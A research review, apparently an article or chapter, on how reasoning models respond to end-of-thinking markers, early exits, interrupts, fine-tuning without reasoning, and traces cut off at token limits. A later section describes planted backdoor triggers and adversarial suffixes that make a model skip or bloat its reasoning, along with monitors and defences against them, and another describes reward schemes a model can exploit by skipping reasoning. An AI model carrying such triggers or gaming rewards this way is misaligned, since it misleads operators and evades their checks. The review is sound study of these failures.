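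This makes it harder to blame the insertion itself. A model has usually finished reasoning when it closes its own trace, whereas an inserted marker usually comes earlier. Inserting the marker near the natural end seems to work fairly well. The amount of reasoning left therefore probably matters more than whether the model wrote the marker itself, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

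The text before the second marker supports this view. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on AIME, affected answers contained a median of 4,674 tokens before the last marker and 463 after it. The word "Wait", which these models often write when they reconsider a step, appeared a median of 22 times before the marker and not at all after it.

Koh and colleagues also compared 168 affected runs with uninterrupted runs on the same questions. The more reasoning the exit had removed, the longer the text before the last marker tended to be (a correlation of 0.67). The length of the text after that marker instead correlated with the length of the model's normal answer (0.71). The model seems to have continued its trace in the answer field, closed it again, and then answered.

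The researchers call this "spurious CoT termination" (CoT stands for chain of thought). It is a form of reasoning token overflow, which R1 also showed when others forced its trace to close early. The regeneration rate counts only cases with a second marker, so it misses reasoning that reaches the token limit first or ends without another marker. With DynaSoR, 51 of the smallest model's 2,087 answers contained "Wait", but only two of those had a second marker, and 31 reached the token limit. The model's low regeneration rate therefore makes its transitions look cleaner than they were, though the 51 answers are a small share of the total.

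Continued reasoning after an early exit can undo much of the saving in tokens. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average trace shrank from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, but its average answer grew from 636 to 2,282. The longer answers offset about three-quarters of the tokens saved in the trace, although a more generous answer limit in the early-exit runs may account for part of this.

### Turning up the attention on the marker

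The end-of-thinking marker normally ends a model's reasoning. Koh and colleagues suspected that models reason past it when later tokens attend to it too weakly, and they tested this by changing the attention directly.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It works in many units, called heads, spread over many layers. In each head, the process runs as follows:

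1. The model gives every earlier token a score, which depends on how relevant that token appears to be at the current position.
2. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. The head combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights.

Let *I* be the position of the inserted marker and *i* a later position, somewhere in the answer. The score that position *i* gives to the marker is *s*(*i*, *I*). Koh and colleagues added a constant, *α*, to that score:

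*s*′(*i*, *I*) = *s*(*i*, *I*) + *α*, for every *i* > *I*

They made this change in every head and layer, left the other scores alone, and recomputed the weights with softmax. A positive *α* gives the marker more influence over the answer, and a negative one gives it less. The trace doesn't change, because the edit applies only to positions after the marker.

Small values of *α* can have large effects, because softmax is exponential. If the marker originally has weight *w*, its new weight is

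*w*′ = *w*·e^*α* ÷ (1 − *w* + *w*·e^*α*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the marker gets 1% of the attention in some head. Setting *α* = 2 raises that to about 7%, and *α* = 4 raises it to about 36%. Koh and colleagues used *α* = 4 for R1-Distill-14B and *α* = 2 for the other models in their main comparison. At *α* = 8, generation became unstable.

More attention to the marker reduced the failure. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the average regeneration rate fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer length fell from 1,252 tokens to 667. Negative values often made answers longer or second markers more common.

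The position mattered too. Adding the constant to the opening marker, or to the token ten places before the inserted marker, did not clearly improve results, and adding it to the token immediately before the inserted marker made them worse. This is good evidence that attention to the marker itself causally affects whether the model moves on to its answer.

The test is weaker evidence for the original suspicion because it shows that extra attention can stop continued reasoning, but not that the affected runs had started with unusually little attention. Pushing every head towards one token is also a crude intervention that could override whatever was keeping the reasoning going.

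It also worked less well on QwQ-32B, where the regeneration rate with DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues think this model may have learned a pattern of writing a second marker, and that increasing attention to the first marker doesn't remove this pattern.

### What the continued reasoning was worth

Stopping the reasoning had a price. R1-Distill-14B with DEER had written a second marker on 99 of the MATH-500 problems. Koh and colleagues reran the answers to these problems with *α* = 4 and compared them with the rest of the set:

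| MATH-500 problems | Regeneration rate | Accuracy | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 affected, no change to attention | 100% | 91.9% | 1,678 tokens |
| 99 affected, more attention to the marker | 19.2% | 79.8% | 777 tokens |
| 401 unaffected, no change to attention | 0% | 86.3% | 627 tokens |
| 401 unaffected, more attention to the marker | 1.0% | 89.5% | 376 tokens |

The first row is 100% by definition, because the researchers chose problems where a second marker had appeared. The fall to 19.2% is still large, and chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it, because there were few new cases among the other 401 problems.

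The drop in accuracy amounts to 12 fewer correct answers on the 99 problems. On those problems, at least, the continued reasoning helped. The early exit had removed steps that the model needed, and the model made up for some of them in the answer field. Koh and colleagues interpret the loss in much the same way and attribute it mainly to badly chosen exit points.

On the other 401 problems, the model got 13 more right, so its overall accuracy barely changed, from 87.4% to 87.6%. But shorter answers helped slightly where the model had been ready to answer and hurt where it hadn't.

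Other methods produced similar results without changing the attention. Inserting a second marker right after the first cut the average regeneration rate for R1-Distill-14B from 16.3% to 4.4% and left accuracy at 73.3%. Adding a sentence before the marker to say that the final answer would follow cut the rate to 0.1%, and accuracy rose slightly to 74.6%.

The success of that sentence suggests that the model responds to the whole passage around the marker. When these models end their own reasoning, they often write a boxed final result just before they close the trace. An early exit usually inserts the marker in the middle of text that reads like unfinished work, with no boxed result before it.

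Koh and colleagues also tried blocking the marker so that the model couldn't write it a second time. Answers grew to 2,189 tokens on average, and accuracy fell to 69.4%. So the second marker is a sign of the problem rather than the cause, and it seems to help the model finish.

### Models that are interrupted or told to hurry

Users may also want to cut reasoning short because they need an answer immediately. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* on mathematics and programming problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. For each problem, they recorded a full trace, cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and had the model continue from each cut.

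The researchers closed the trace with the end-of-thinking marker, which they call a hard interrupt. Accuracy generally improved the later they did this, as expected if the partial trace was useful. But after early interrupts on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the models often continued to reason in their answers, making them up to ten times as long as usual. The researchers call this "reasoning leakage", and it is another case of reasoning token overflow.

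A stricter version required the output after the marker to begin in the format of a final answer. This tended to shorten answers on mathematics, but it also reduced accuracy. It made little difference on programming, because the models often kept reasoning in their code comments.

Some of the extra text did not affect the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, sometimes gave its result immediately and wrote the reasoning afterwards. A long answer alone therefore does not show that the model was still working towards a result. The loss of accuracy when the format left no room for that work is better evidence.

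Qwen3-14B's low regeneration rate means that it seldom writes a second marker, but it may still do much more work than usual in its answer when stopped early. When DynaSoR stopped it early in the experiments by Koh and colleagues, its answers averaged 1,786 tokens, against 822 after a full trace. A closely related model, Qwen3-8B, leaked reasoning after early interrupts in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

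Telling a model to hurry can cause the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues tested a soft interrupt, which added an instruction to speed up but left the model to close the trace itself. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less, while Magistral changed little. Accuracy on easy problems was close to normal.

On AIME and LiveCodeBench, however, the models sometimes closed the trace almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", defined as closing the trace after using less than 1% of the remaining context limit. Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for up to 80% of the lost performance. In a comparison where the models were interrupted 30% of the way through the trace, panic accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.

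Those two shares can make panic sound more common than it was. When Wu and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-8B at the 30% point on AIME, panic was damaging but rare, occurring in 3.8% of runs. The rate rose to 13.1% when they had also asked for very terse reasoning from the start.

### An empty trace is different from a short one

In the regeneration results for R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, a second marker became more likely as DEER removed more of the reasoning, up to about 40% of runs when more than nine-tenths was gone. Yet this model never wrote a second marker when Koh and colleagues ran it with an empty trace from the start, as Zhu and colleagues had done. This is puzzling because the trend suggests that removing all the reasoning should produce the most second markers.

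Here are the averages for those runs over the five benchmarks, next to runs with a full trace:

| Model | Regeneration rate, empty trace | Answer length, empty trace | Answer length, full trace | Accuracy, empty trace | Accuracy, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 3.4% | 2,138 tokens | 769 tokens | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.0% | 1,004 tokens | 547 tokens | 57.7% | 76.9% |
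| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 2,903 tokens | 822 tokens | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.3% | 4,794 tokens | 636 tokens | 79.7% | 83.1% |

The most likely explanation is that the marker's effect depends on the text before it. With an empty trace, only the question comes before the marker, and the model can answer as an ordinary chat model would, by explaining its solution in a few steps. In the middle of a trace, the marker follows a half-finished calculation, often with an idea the model hasn't checked yet. That text makes more reasoning likely, and a single token may not be enough to change that. Neither research group tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that a sentence announcing the final answer made the marker much more effective.

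The table also shows that an empty trace doesn't remove all the reasoning, since every model wrote a longer answer than it did after a full trace. For the first three models, though, the whole output was 54% to 79% shorter than the usual trace and answer together, and accuracy was 16 to 19 percentage points lower. For these models, Zhu and colleagues seem to be largely right, and the markers turn off most of the extended reasoning.

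QwQ-32B is the exception. With an empty trace, its output was only about 13% shorter than normal and its accuracy was 3.4 points lower. It appears to have done nearly all its usual reasoning in the answer field, and in most runs it ended that reasoning with its own marker.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate for the same model. The results probably differ partly because the two groups counted different things. Zhu and colleagues measured whether the model skips the thinking phase, and an output can pass that test if nothing appears between the first two markers, whatever follows them. Koh and colleagues looked at what the model wrote after those markers.

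But the measures can't explain the whole gap between the two groups' results, because Zhu and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B's output length and accuracy on AIME each fell by more than 60%. The two groups sampled tokens differently, and AIME is harder than most of the five benchmarks behind the averages in the table. It isn't clear that either difference could produce such a large gap, so the effect of an empty trace on this model remains in dispute.

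Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits the later findings better. They had a second model read the trace every 200 tokens and close it when the reasoning seemed sufficient. With the four distilled R1 models, this cut total output by 55% to 74% and slightly improved accuracy, which they present as a useful application of the switch. Their cost figures for AIME, however, show that the answers were now longer than the traces:

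| Distilled R1 model | Mean trace length | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1,507 tokens | 2,917 tokens |
| 7 billion | 1,267 tokens | 4,031 tokens |
| 14 billion | 989 tokens | 5,850 tokens |
| 32 billion | 654 tokens | 5,241 tokens |

For comparison, Koh and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model's answers on AIME averaged 1,258 tokens after a full trace. Much of the reasoning had probably moved into the answer field here too, which would help explain why accuracy held up. Total token use did fall, but the marker may have stopped less of the reasoning than the short traces suggest.

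### Who wrote the marker

When a model writes the marker itself, it does so partly because the preceding tokens have already made an answer the likely next step. An inserted marker is identical in form, but the text before it may not have prepared the model to answer. This would explain why Koh and colleagues saw no second markers after natural endings.

Panic is a useful check on this account, because the model writes its own marker while most of the work is still undone. The models that Wu and colleagues describe then gave up the reasoning and answered wrongly, which suggests that unfinished work alone doesn't make models reason past the marker. The instruction to hurry had apparently made an immediate answer likely before the marker appeared. However, Wu and colleagues didn't count second markers, so the comparison with natural endings is only indirect.

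The suffix attacks may work in a similar way. The model reads a text that makes both markers likely, writes them itself, and then produces mostly short output on MATH-500. This is closer to panic than to someone else inserting a marker, although the trace is empty in one case and only cut short in the other.

These findings don't give a rule that holds for every model. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) studied injected text rather than attempts to stop reasoning, and likewise found that the effect of thinking tags depends on the model. An operator who wants to use the marker as a switch would need to test it on the particular model and measure the length and content of the answers as well as the length of the trace.

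## Empty reasoning as a product of training

The attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested make a model skip its reasoning on chosen questions. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect without an attacker. Companies often adapt an open reasoning model by training it further on their own questions and answers, which rarely include any reasoning. According to the training explanation, the model then leaves out or breaks off its reasoning trace because training rewarded it for doing so.

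### What the loss rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the model gets a question and a target output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the target more probable. The quantity that training reduces is called the loss:

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the target, and the sum runs over the whole target.

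Twist and colleagues compare two formats for training targets that have an answer but no reasoning. The "empty-think" format puts both thinking markers before the answer with nothing between them, and the "no-think" format leaves the markers out. The first format puts the end-of-thinking marker where the model would have started to reason, and the second puts the first word of the answer there.

Suppose that a model gives this token a probability of 0.1% before fine-tuning. The token then adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. Once the probability reaches 90%, it adds only about 0.1. Few other tokens can reduce the loss this much, because a capable model already predicts most words of an answer fairly well. Training raises the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the push stays near its maximum while *p* is low. Every example also trains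 this same step, even though the answers differ.

The loss does not measure how much the reasoning helped. During training, the model predicts each word of the answer given the correct earlier words, so it never has to find the answer on its own.

### Chemistry lessons without reasoning

Twist and colleagues tested this on the four open models whose traces they had measured without fine-tuning. The training data were 2,674 chemistry questions, each with a short explanation followed by the answer. They fine-tuned each model on three passes through the data, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on other chemistry questions, GSM8K and the coding tasks.

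The table gives the chemistry results before and after fine-tuning, averaged over two training runs.

| Model | Format | Valid traces, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Invalid traces after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty-think | 73.0% → 0.0% | 28.9% → 54.1% | All empty |
| Qwen3-8B | No-think | 73.0% → 0.0% | 28.9% → 52.3% | All missing |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty-think | 73.0% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 51.4% | All empty |
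| Nemotron-7B | No-think | 73.0% → 0.0% | 34.0% → 53.5% | All missing |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty-think | 57.4% → 70.9% | 32.4% → 43.2% | Half empty, half missing |
| Llama-R1-8B | No-think | 57.4% → 0.2% | 32.4% → 54.5% | All missing |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty-think | 83.6% → 61.5% | 23.8% → 22.9% | Nearly all truncated |
| Olmo-3-7B | No-think | 83.6% → 59.2% | 23.8% → 19.9% | All truncated |

Twist and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces in either format. Their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so the fine-tuning would have looked successful from accuracy alone.

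The change was also fast. In both runs with the empty-think format, Qwen3-8B's valid traces fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700. Each step used four examples, so most valid traces had disappeared before training had covered two-thirds of the data.

Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from no longer writing reasoning traces, because a model that answers at once can't break off partway through a trace, as Qwen3-8B often had on chemistry. But even when it finished a trace, it had been right only 39.6% of the time, so the rise to 54.1% must also reflect something it learned from the chemistry data.

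The loss explanation doesn't fit Llama-R1-8B well in the empty-think format. The loss rewarded an empty trace in every example, yet the share of valid traces rose. Twist and colleagues don't explain this. Minimizing the loss favors learning to produce empty traces, but evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will produce them when it generates text freely.

### Does the habit spread?

On GSM8K, which covers a subject outside the fine-tuning data, Qwen3-8B fine-tuned in the empty-think format still produced valid traces on 60% of problems. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, but it was right 98% of the time when it still reasoned. Twist and colleagues interpret this as the model reasoning less often but no worse. They also had GPT-5-mini check 100 valid traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, and it judged 94 of the earlier traces and 92 of the later ones correct.

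Most of the lost accuracy came from truncated traces rather than empty ones. Outputs with valid traces supplied about 59 of the 80 percentage points of accuracy, and outputs without them supplied the other 20 or so. Of all outputs, 21.7% had empty traces and 18.2% had truncated ones. A truncated output has no usable answer, so nearly all of those 20 points came from outputs with empty traces, which means that the model got about 93% of those problems right without reasoning. School mathematics may be too easy for an empty trace to do much harm, and the model may have skipped its reasoning mainly on the easier problems.

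A model can keep producing valid reasoning traces and still lose accuracy, so the number of traces is not a reliable measure of how well it works. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on 58.6% of GSM8K problems after no-think training and on 100% after empty-think training, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70% in both cases.

The safer format also differed between models. Qwen3-8B kept 96% of its GSM8K traces with the no-think format, far more than with the empty-think format that its own template uses. Its earlier training may explain the difference. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers left an empty thinking block in the non-thinking training examples so that others could switch reasoning off by supplying the same block. Fine-tuning with empty blocks may therefore strengthen this existing switch, although nobody has tested this directly.

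The loss of reasoning can be largely limited to the subject a model was fine-tuned on. After fine-tuning on chemistry, Nemotron-7B reasoned on none of the chemistry questions but on more than 99% of GSM8K problems. When Twist and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code in the empty-think format, its reasoning traces also disappeared most completely in the subject it was trained on, though mathematics training removed them from chemistry too. The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its chemistry traces. With a lower learning rate, the loss came later, but the models learned less chemistry.

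Fine-tuning a model for other purposes can also stop it from thinking. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), a study of German tumour diagnoses, mentions in passing that Qwen3 models no longer used their thinking process after fine-tuning. This probably did little harm, since thinking had not improved accuracy on this task and took more than 100 times as long.

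### Olmo-3-7B stops halfway

Olmo-3-7B hardly ever produced an empty trace on chemistry or mathematics. Its template writes the opening marker, and the model then began to reason but often didn't finish. Twist and colleagues separated early stops from cut-offs at the limit in one of the two training runs:

| Training | Chemistry: truncated | Chemistry: cut off at the limit | GSM8K: truncated | GSM8K: cut off at the limit |
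|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-think | 41.8% | 39.8% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| Empty-think | 39.1% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Teacher-written traces | 77.7% | 12.1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the no-think model's truncated traces on chemistry reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, whereas nearly all of those on mathematics stopped early.

The training format is a plausible cause of the early stops. A no-think example gives an explanation and an answer, then ends, with no markers. If the model repeats that pattern after the template has opened a trace, it will explain, answer and stop without closing the trace. This would also explain why early stops were less common after empty-think training, which includes the end-of-thinking marker in every example.

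But the bottom row of the table counts against it, because teacher-written traces end with the proper marker and yet produced the most early stops. Twist and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning in Olmo-3-7B's original training may interact badly with later fine-tuning, but say they haven't established this.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had independently seen a loss of reasoning in the same model. They fine-tuned it on medical questions whose answers contained no reasoning. Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and the average output shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. They take the shorter outputs as a sign that the model's reasoning had collapsed. The drop in average length could mean that the traces were generally shorter or that some of them had stopped early.

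### Taking the empty trace out of the loss

If the loss on the empty trace causes the problem, removing that part of the loss should prevent it. This is called loss masking. Each token gets a weight *m*ₜ of 1 or 0, and the loss becomes

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The model still reads a token with weight 0 but is not trained to predict it. Twist and colleagues used the empty-think format with two masks. "Masked-think" gives weight 0 to the empty block. "Response-only" also gives weight 0 to the question, so the model is trained to predict only the answer.

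They compared the masks with a more expensive remedy. GPT-5-mini read each question and its answer and wrote a concise account of the steps between them, which became the reasoning trace in the training data. This produced traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and the rest stayed without one.

Each cell below gives valid traces and then accuracy on chemistry at the end of training. The first results column uses the format each model's template normally produces.

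| Model | Default format | Masked-think | Response-only | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% / 54.1% | 81.4% / 42.8% | 83.0% / 45.1% | 99.2% / 50.8% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.0% / 53.5% | 75.4% / 44.3% | 82.0% / 50.0% | 97.9% / 44.7% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0.2% / 54.5% | 61.7% / 41.8% | 53.7% / 38.9% | 98.2% / 55.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 59.2% / 19.9% | 61.9% / 20.7% | 71.3% / 31.8% | 23.6% / 10.9% |

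For Qwen3-8B, masked-think is close to a controlled test of the mechanism. Only the weight on the empty block differed from empty-think training, with the same questions and answers, yet valid traces ended at 81.4% instead of zero. Nemotron-7B gave nearly the same result. Llama-R1-8B ended lower, at 61.7%, but it had valid traces on only 57.4% of chemistry questions before training. On GSM8K, all three models kept valid traces on at least 99% of problems with either mask.

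Masking left chemistry accuracy (the second number in each cell) 3 to 16 points below the default format. Much of the gap for Qwen3-8B comes from traces that were still truncated. When it finished a trace, it answered more than half of the questions correctly. A company that picks the version that scores best on its own task would still often pick the one that has stopped reasoning.

For Olmo-3-7B the remedies did much less, and one of them did harm. Its valid traces on GSM8K, which stood at 99.6% before fine-tuning, ended as follows:

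- Empty-think: 79.7%
- Masked-think: 69.3%
- Response-only: 52.5%
- No-think: 44.9%
- Teacher-written traces: 21.9%

Plain empty-think training beat both masks here. The masks appear to remove the end-of-thinking marker from the loss along with the rest of the empty block, so the model is not trained to write it. Training on the marker may help a model that is prone to leaving its traces unclosed. This does not explain the result for teacher-written traces, because those examples did train the model to write the marker.

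Shenfeld and colleagues offer another way to work around the missing data. Their method takes the predictions a model makes when shown a worked example and trains the same model to match them without the example. These predictions include reasoning in the model's usual style, even when the example has none. On the medical questions, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy rose to 43.7%, and its outputs stayed nearly as long as before. The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have counted its valid, empty and truncated traces.

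### Rewards for skipping, and for thinking

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers sometimes use this to teach a model to skip reasoning on easy questions. *AdaptThink* (2025), for example, gives a bonus reward whenever the first token is the end-of-thinking marker, while requiring that overall performance not fall.

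Such rewards are easy to set wrongly. *Learning When to Think* (2025) describes a scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point with reasoning and 2 without, while a wrong answer earns 0 with reasoning and −1 without. If *q* is the chance of a right answer with reasoning and *p* the chance without it, reasoning earns *q* on average and skipping it earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. Even if reasoning always gives the right answer, skipping it earns more once *p* exceeds two-thirds. A model that maximizes this reward could therefore skip reasoning and get almost a third of its answers wrong. According to the paper, a model may end up always skipping or always thinking, so its training method lowers the reward for whichever has become too common.

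A model can also stop reasoning when training gives no bonus for skipping it. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) first taught a model that reads documents to answer both with and without reasoning. They then applied GRPO, a widely used method that scores several outputs for the same question against each other. The model soon stopped reasoning on every question. They attribute this to how GRPO spreads a reward over the tokens of an output. If correct outputs of 50 and 1,000 tokens earn the same reward, each token of the shorter one gets 20 times as much.

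*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found the reverse in Qwen3-8B. The reward again depended only on the final answer, but GRPO moved the model towards its thinking mode, and the shift was measurable after one training step. The two results may be compatible, because spreading a penalty over more tokens also weakens it. The length effect should therefore favour short outputs mainly when most outputs are right, which is more likely when the model can read the answer directly from its input. Neither paper tests this explanation, but their results together rule out a general claim that rewarding correct answers teaches models to skip their reasoning.

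Training a model to imitate a teacher that reasons can also make it reason when thinking is switched off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) trained models to match a teacher and then tested them with thinking off. When the teacher had reasoned, between 20% and 70% of the outputs contained an end-of-thinking marker without an opening one, and the outputs were several times their original length. When the teacher had thinking off, at most 2% of the outputs had a stray marker.

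### Triggers that someone planted

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors, or planted triggers, that target a model's reasoning. Some corrupt the logic of the reasoning trace, while others lengthen or shorten it.

The survey's main example of an attack that removes the trace is the trigger that Zhu and colleagues trained into a model. An attack called BadReasoner instead makes the model write a far longer trace, and the attacker can adjust the trigger to control the length. The answer usually stays correct, so the usual measures of a backdoor don't detect the attack. Accuracy on clean inputs stays high, and the rate of wrong answers on triggered inputs stays near zero. For attacks that skip the trace, the survey describes two measures based on whether the model writes one: the share of triggered inputs on which it skips its reasoning, and the share of clean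 inputs on which it still reasons.

The same training loss can produce both a planted trigger and an accidental habit. Fine-tuning made chemistry questions work much like a trigger in Nemotron-7B, although nobody intended this. It isn't clear whether the model responds to the subject or to the way the questions are written, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training data. It is also unclear whether developers intended the empty traces on political subjects.

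Several of the defences that Hu and colleagues describe look for faulty logic in the trace, and they have nothing to examine when the trace is empty. Other defences could still work:

- A monitor can flag reasoning of unusual length.
- A program can mask random words in the input and compare the outputs, because removing a trigger tends to change the output more than removing an ordinary word.
- An operator with access to the model's parameters can search its internal activity for the shift that a trigger causes, and train it away.

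Anyone who counts traces can easily spot an empty one, but it is much harder to tell whether the cause was a planted trigger, careless fine-tuning, or a non-thinking mode working as designed. Researchers developed most of these defences against backdoors that change the answer, and the survey gives no detection rates for backdoors that empty the trace. It also warns that attackers can adapt to known detection methods, and that the most thorough repairs need access to the model's parameters, which customers of a closed model don't have.

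### From a learned habit to an attack

There is strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove reasoning traces, especially because changing the loss on a few tokens prevented this loss of reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. It is much less certain how common the problem is in deployed models. Twist and colleagues tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on one chemistry dataset, with one fine-tuning method and greedy decoding. Larger models, or models already trained on a mix of reasoning and answer-only examples, could behave differently.

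Nobody has proved that adversarial prompts exploit the same habit, either. The suffixes that Zhu and colleagues found can empty a model's trace without any change to its parameters, so the model must already be able to close a trace immediately. It may have learned to do this from training examples that contained no reasoning. But an automated search can also find inputs that raise a token's probability for reasons unrelated to such examples.

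Their retraining experiment comes closest to linking the vulnerability to training. Retraining the smallest distilled model on examples that return to reasoning after skipping it made the suffixes less effective. This shows that training can change how vulnerable a model is, but not where the vulnerability came from. A more direct test would fine-tune the same model with and without a mask on the empty trace, then compare how often the same suffixes succeed on questions where both versions normally reason.

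## Reasoning that never ends and is cut off at the limit

Fine-tuning can teach a model to close its trace before it starts reasoning. In the opposite failure, the model keeps checking, restarting or repeating itself until the output reaches its token limit with the trace still open. According to the convergence explanation, this failure causes many missing answers.

Small models often reason endlessly on ordinary questions, with no attacker involved. But a model that would eventually finish can also hit the limit, and its cut-off reasoning can look the same as reasoning that would never end.

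### A trace with a constant chance of closing

A simple calculation shows how easily cut-offs can become common. Suppose that a model reasons in steps of about 100 tokens and closes the trace at the end of each step with probability *p*, whatever it has written so far. The trace survives one step with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that it is still open after *n* steps is

*P*(open after *n* steps) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

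With no limit, the average trace would last 1/*p* steps. A limit of 32,000 tokens allows 320 steps, and one of 64,000 allows 640:

| Chance of closing at each step | Average length with no limit | Cut off at 32,000 tokens | Cut off at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 tokens | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 tokens | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 20,000 tokens | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25% | 40,000 tokens | 45% | 20% |

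Halving *p* from 1% to 0.5% raises the share of cut-offs from 4% to 20%, about the same effect as halving the limit. Anything that makes the model slightly less likely to conclude, such as a harder question, can therefore leave a large share of questions unanswered.

In real traces, *p* is not constant. It rises when a calculation is nearly done and falls in a loop, because repeated text makes further repetition likely. If *p* were constant, a longer limit would always solve the problem, because doubling the limit would square the share of unfinished traces. But if *p* drops close to zero, no practical limit is long enough.

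The value of *p* also differs between questions. The traces still open after 20,000 tokens come mostly from questions with a low *p*, so the average chance of closing can fall as traces get longer, even if it stays constant within each trace.

### Small models that run to the limit

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), mainly at the programming-tools company JetBrains, encountered the problem while comparing their own model with others. They report in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B reasoned indefinitely without closing the trace on "a non-trivial fraction of prompts". They give no rate, but say that running these models without a cap is expensive and produces benchmark scores near zero.

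They therefore set a reasoning budget, a number of tokens after which the serving system forces the model to stop reasoning. Qwen publishes no recommended budget for models of this size, so they chose 32,000 tokens for every thinking model, a figure they call generous but arbitrary. With this budget, Qwen3.5-4B scored 68.3% on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

On its own, the report is weak evidence about deployed models because Kojic and colleagues used greedy or nearly greedy decoding, which may have caused some of the endless reasoning.

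But small models also fail to finish when their tokens are sampled at random. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two families of vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on MathVision, a set of 3,040 mathematics problems with pictures. The limit was 32,768 tokens. They counted unfinished traces as wrong answers, so overall accuracy is the share of traces that finished multiplied by the accuracy of those traces.

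| Model | Traces that finished | Accuracy of finished traces | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.1% | 30.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 64.5% | 62.2% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | about 90% | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 52.4% | 38.5% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 69.0% | 52.9% | 36.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | about 84% | 59.1% | 49.9% |

(The finishing rates for the two 4B models follow from the other columns.)

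Qwen3.5-4B finished about nine in ten traces here, so the decoding method probably contributed to its near-zero scores in the JetBrains tests. The same pattern appears in InternVL3.5, so the problem isn't unique to Qwen.

Tan and colleagues conclude that small models lose accuracy mainly because they fail to finish, and much less because they reason badly. This is slightly overstated, because finished traces probably come from easier problems, so the 2B model would not have reached 62.2% accuracy if every trace had finished.

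Few of the unfinished traces were word-for-word loops. For Qwen3.5-2B, 31.8% of all traces reached the limit while the model was still correcting itself, and only 3.7% repeated the same text verbatim. However, a trace counted as a loop only if a passage of 32 to 300 tokens occurred five times in a row, so the test would miss a model that makes the same check in new words each time.

Models also loop outside the reasoning trace. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers averaged 14,700 tokens, though they should have been concise. When the researchers cut each loop where it began and let the model resume briefly, the average fell to 6,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 15.3% to 23.1%. A missing end-of-thinking marker can't explain these loops, because the model wasn't in its reasoning phase. At least for the smallest model, failure to finish seems to be a general weakness in long outputs.

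### Slow or stuck?

Raising the limit helps separate slow traces from endless ones. When Tan and colleagues raised it to 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished traces ended, but fewer than a quarter gave the right answer. If that share held for the 2B model, the extra tokens would raise its accuracy from 40.1% to at most 49%.

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, ran the same kind of test on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 8,983 problems, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. At 32,000 tokens, 544 traces (6.1%) had not ended. When Lorup continued them up to 80,000 tokens, all but 21 ended.

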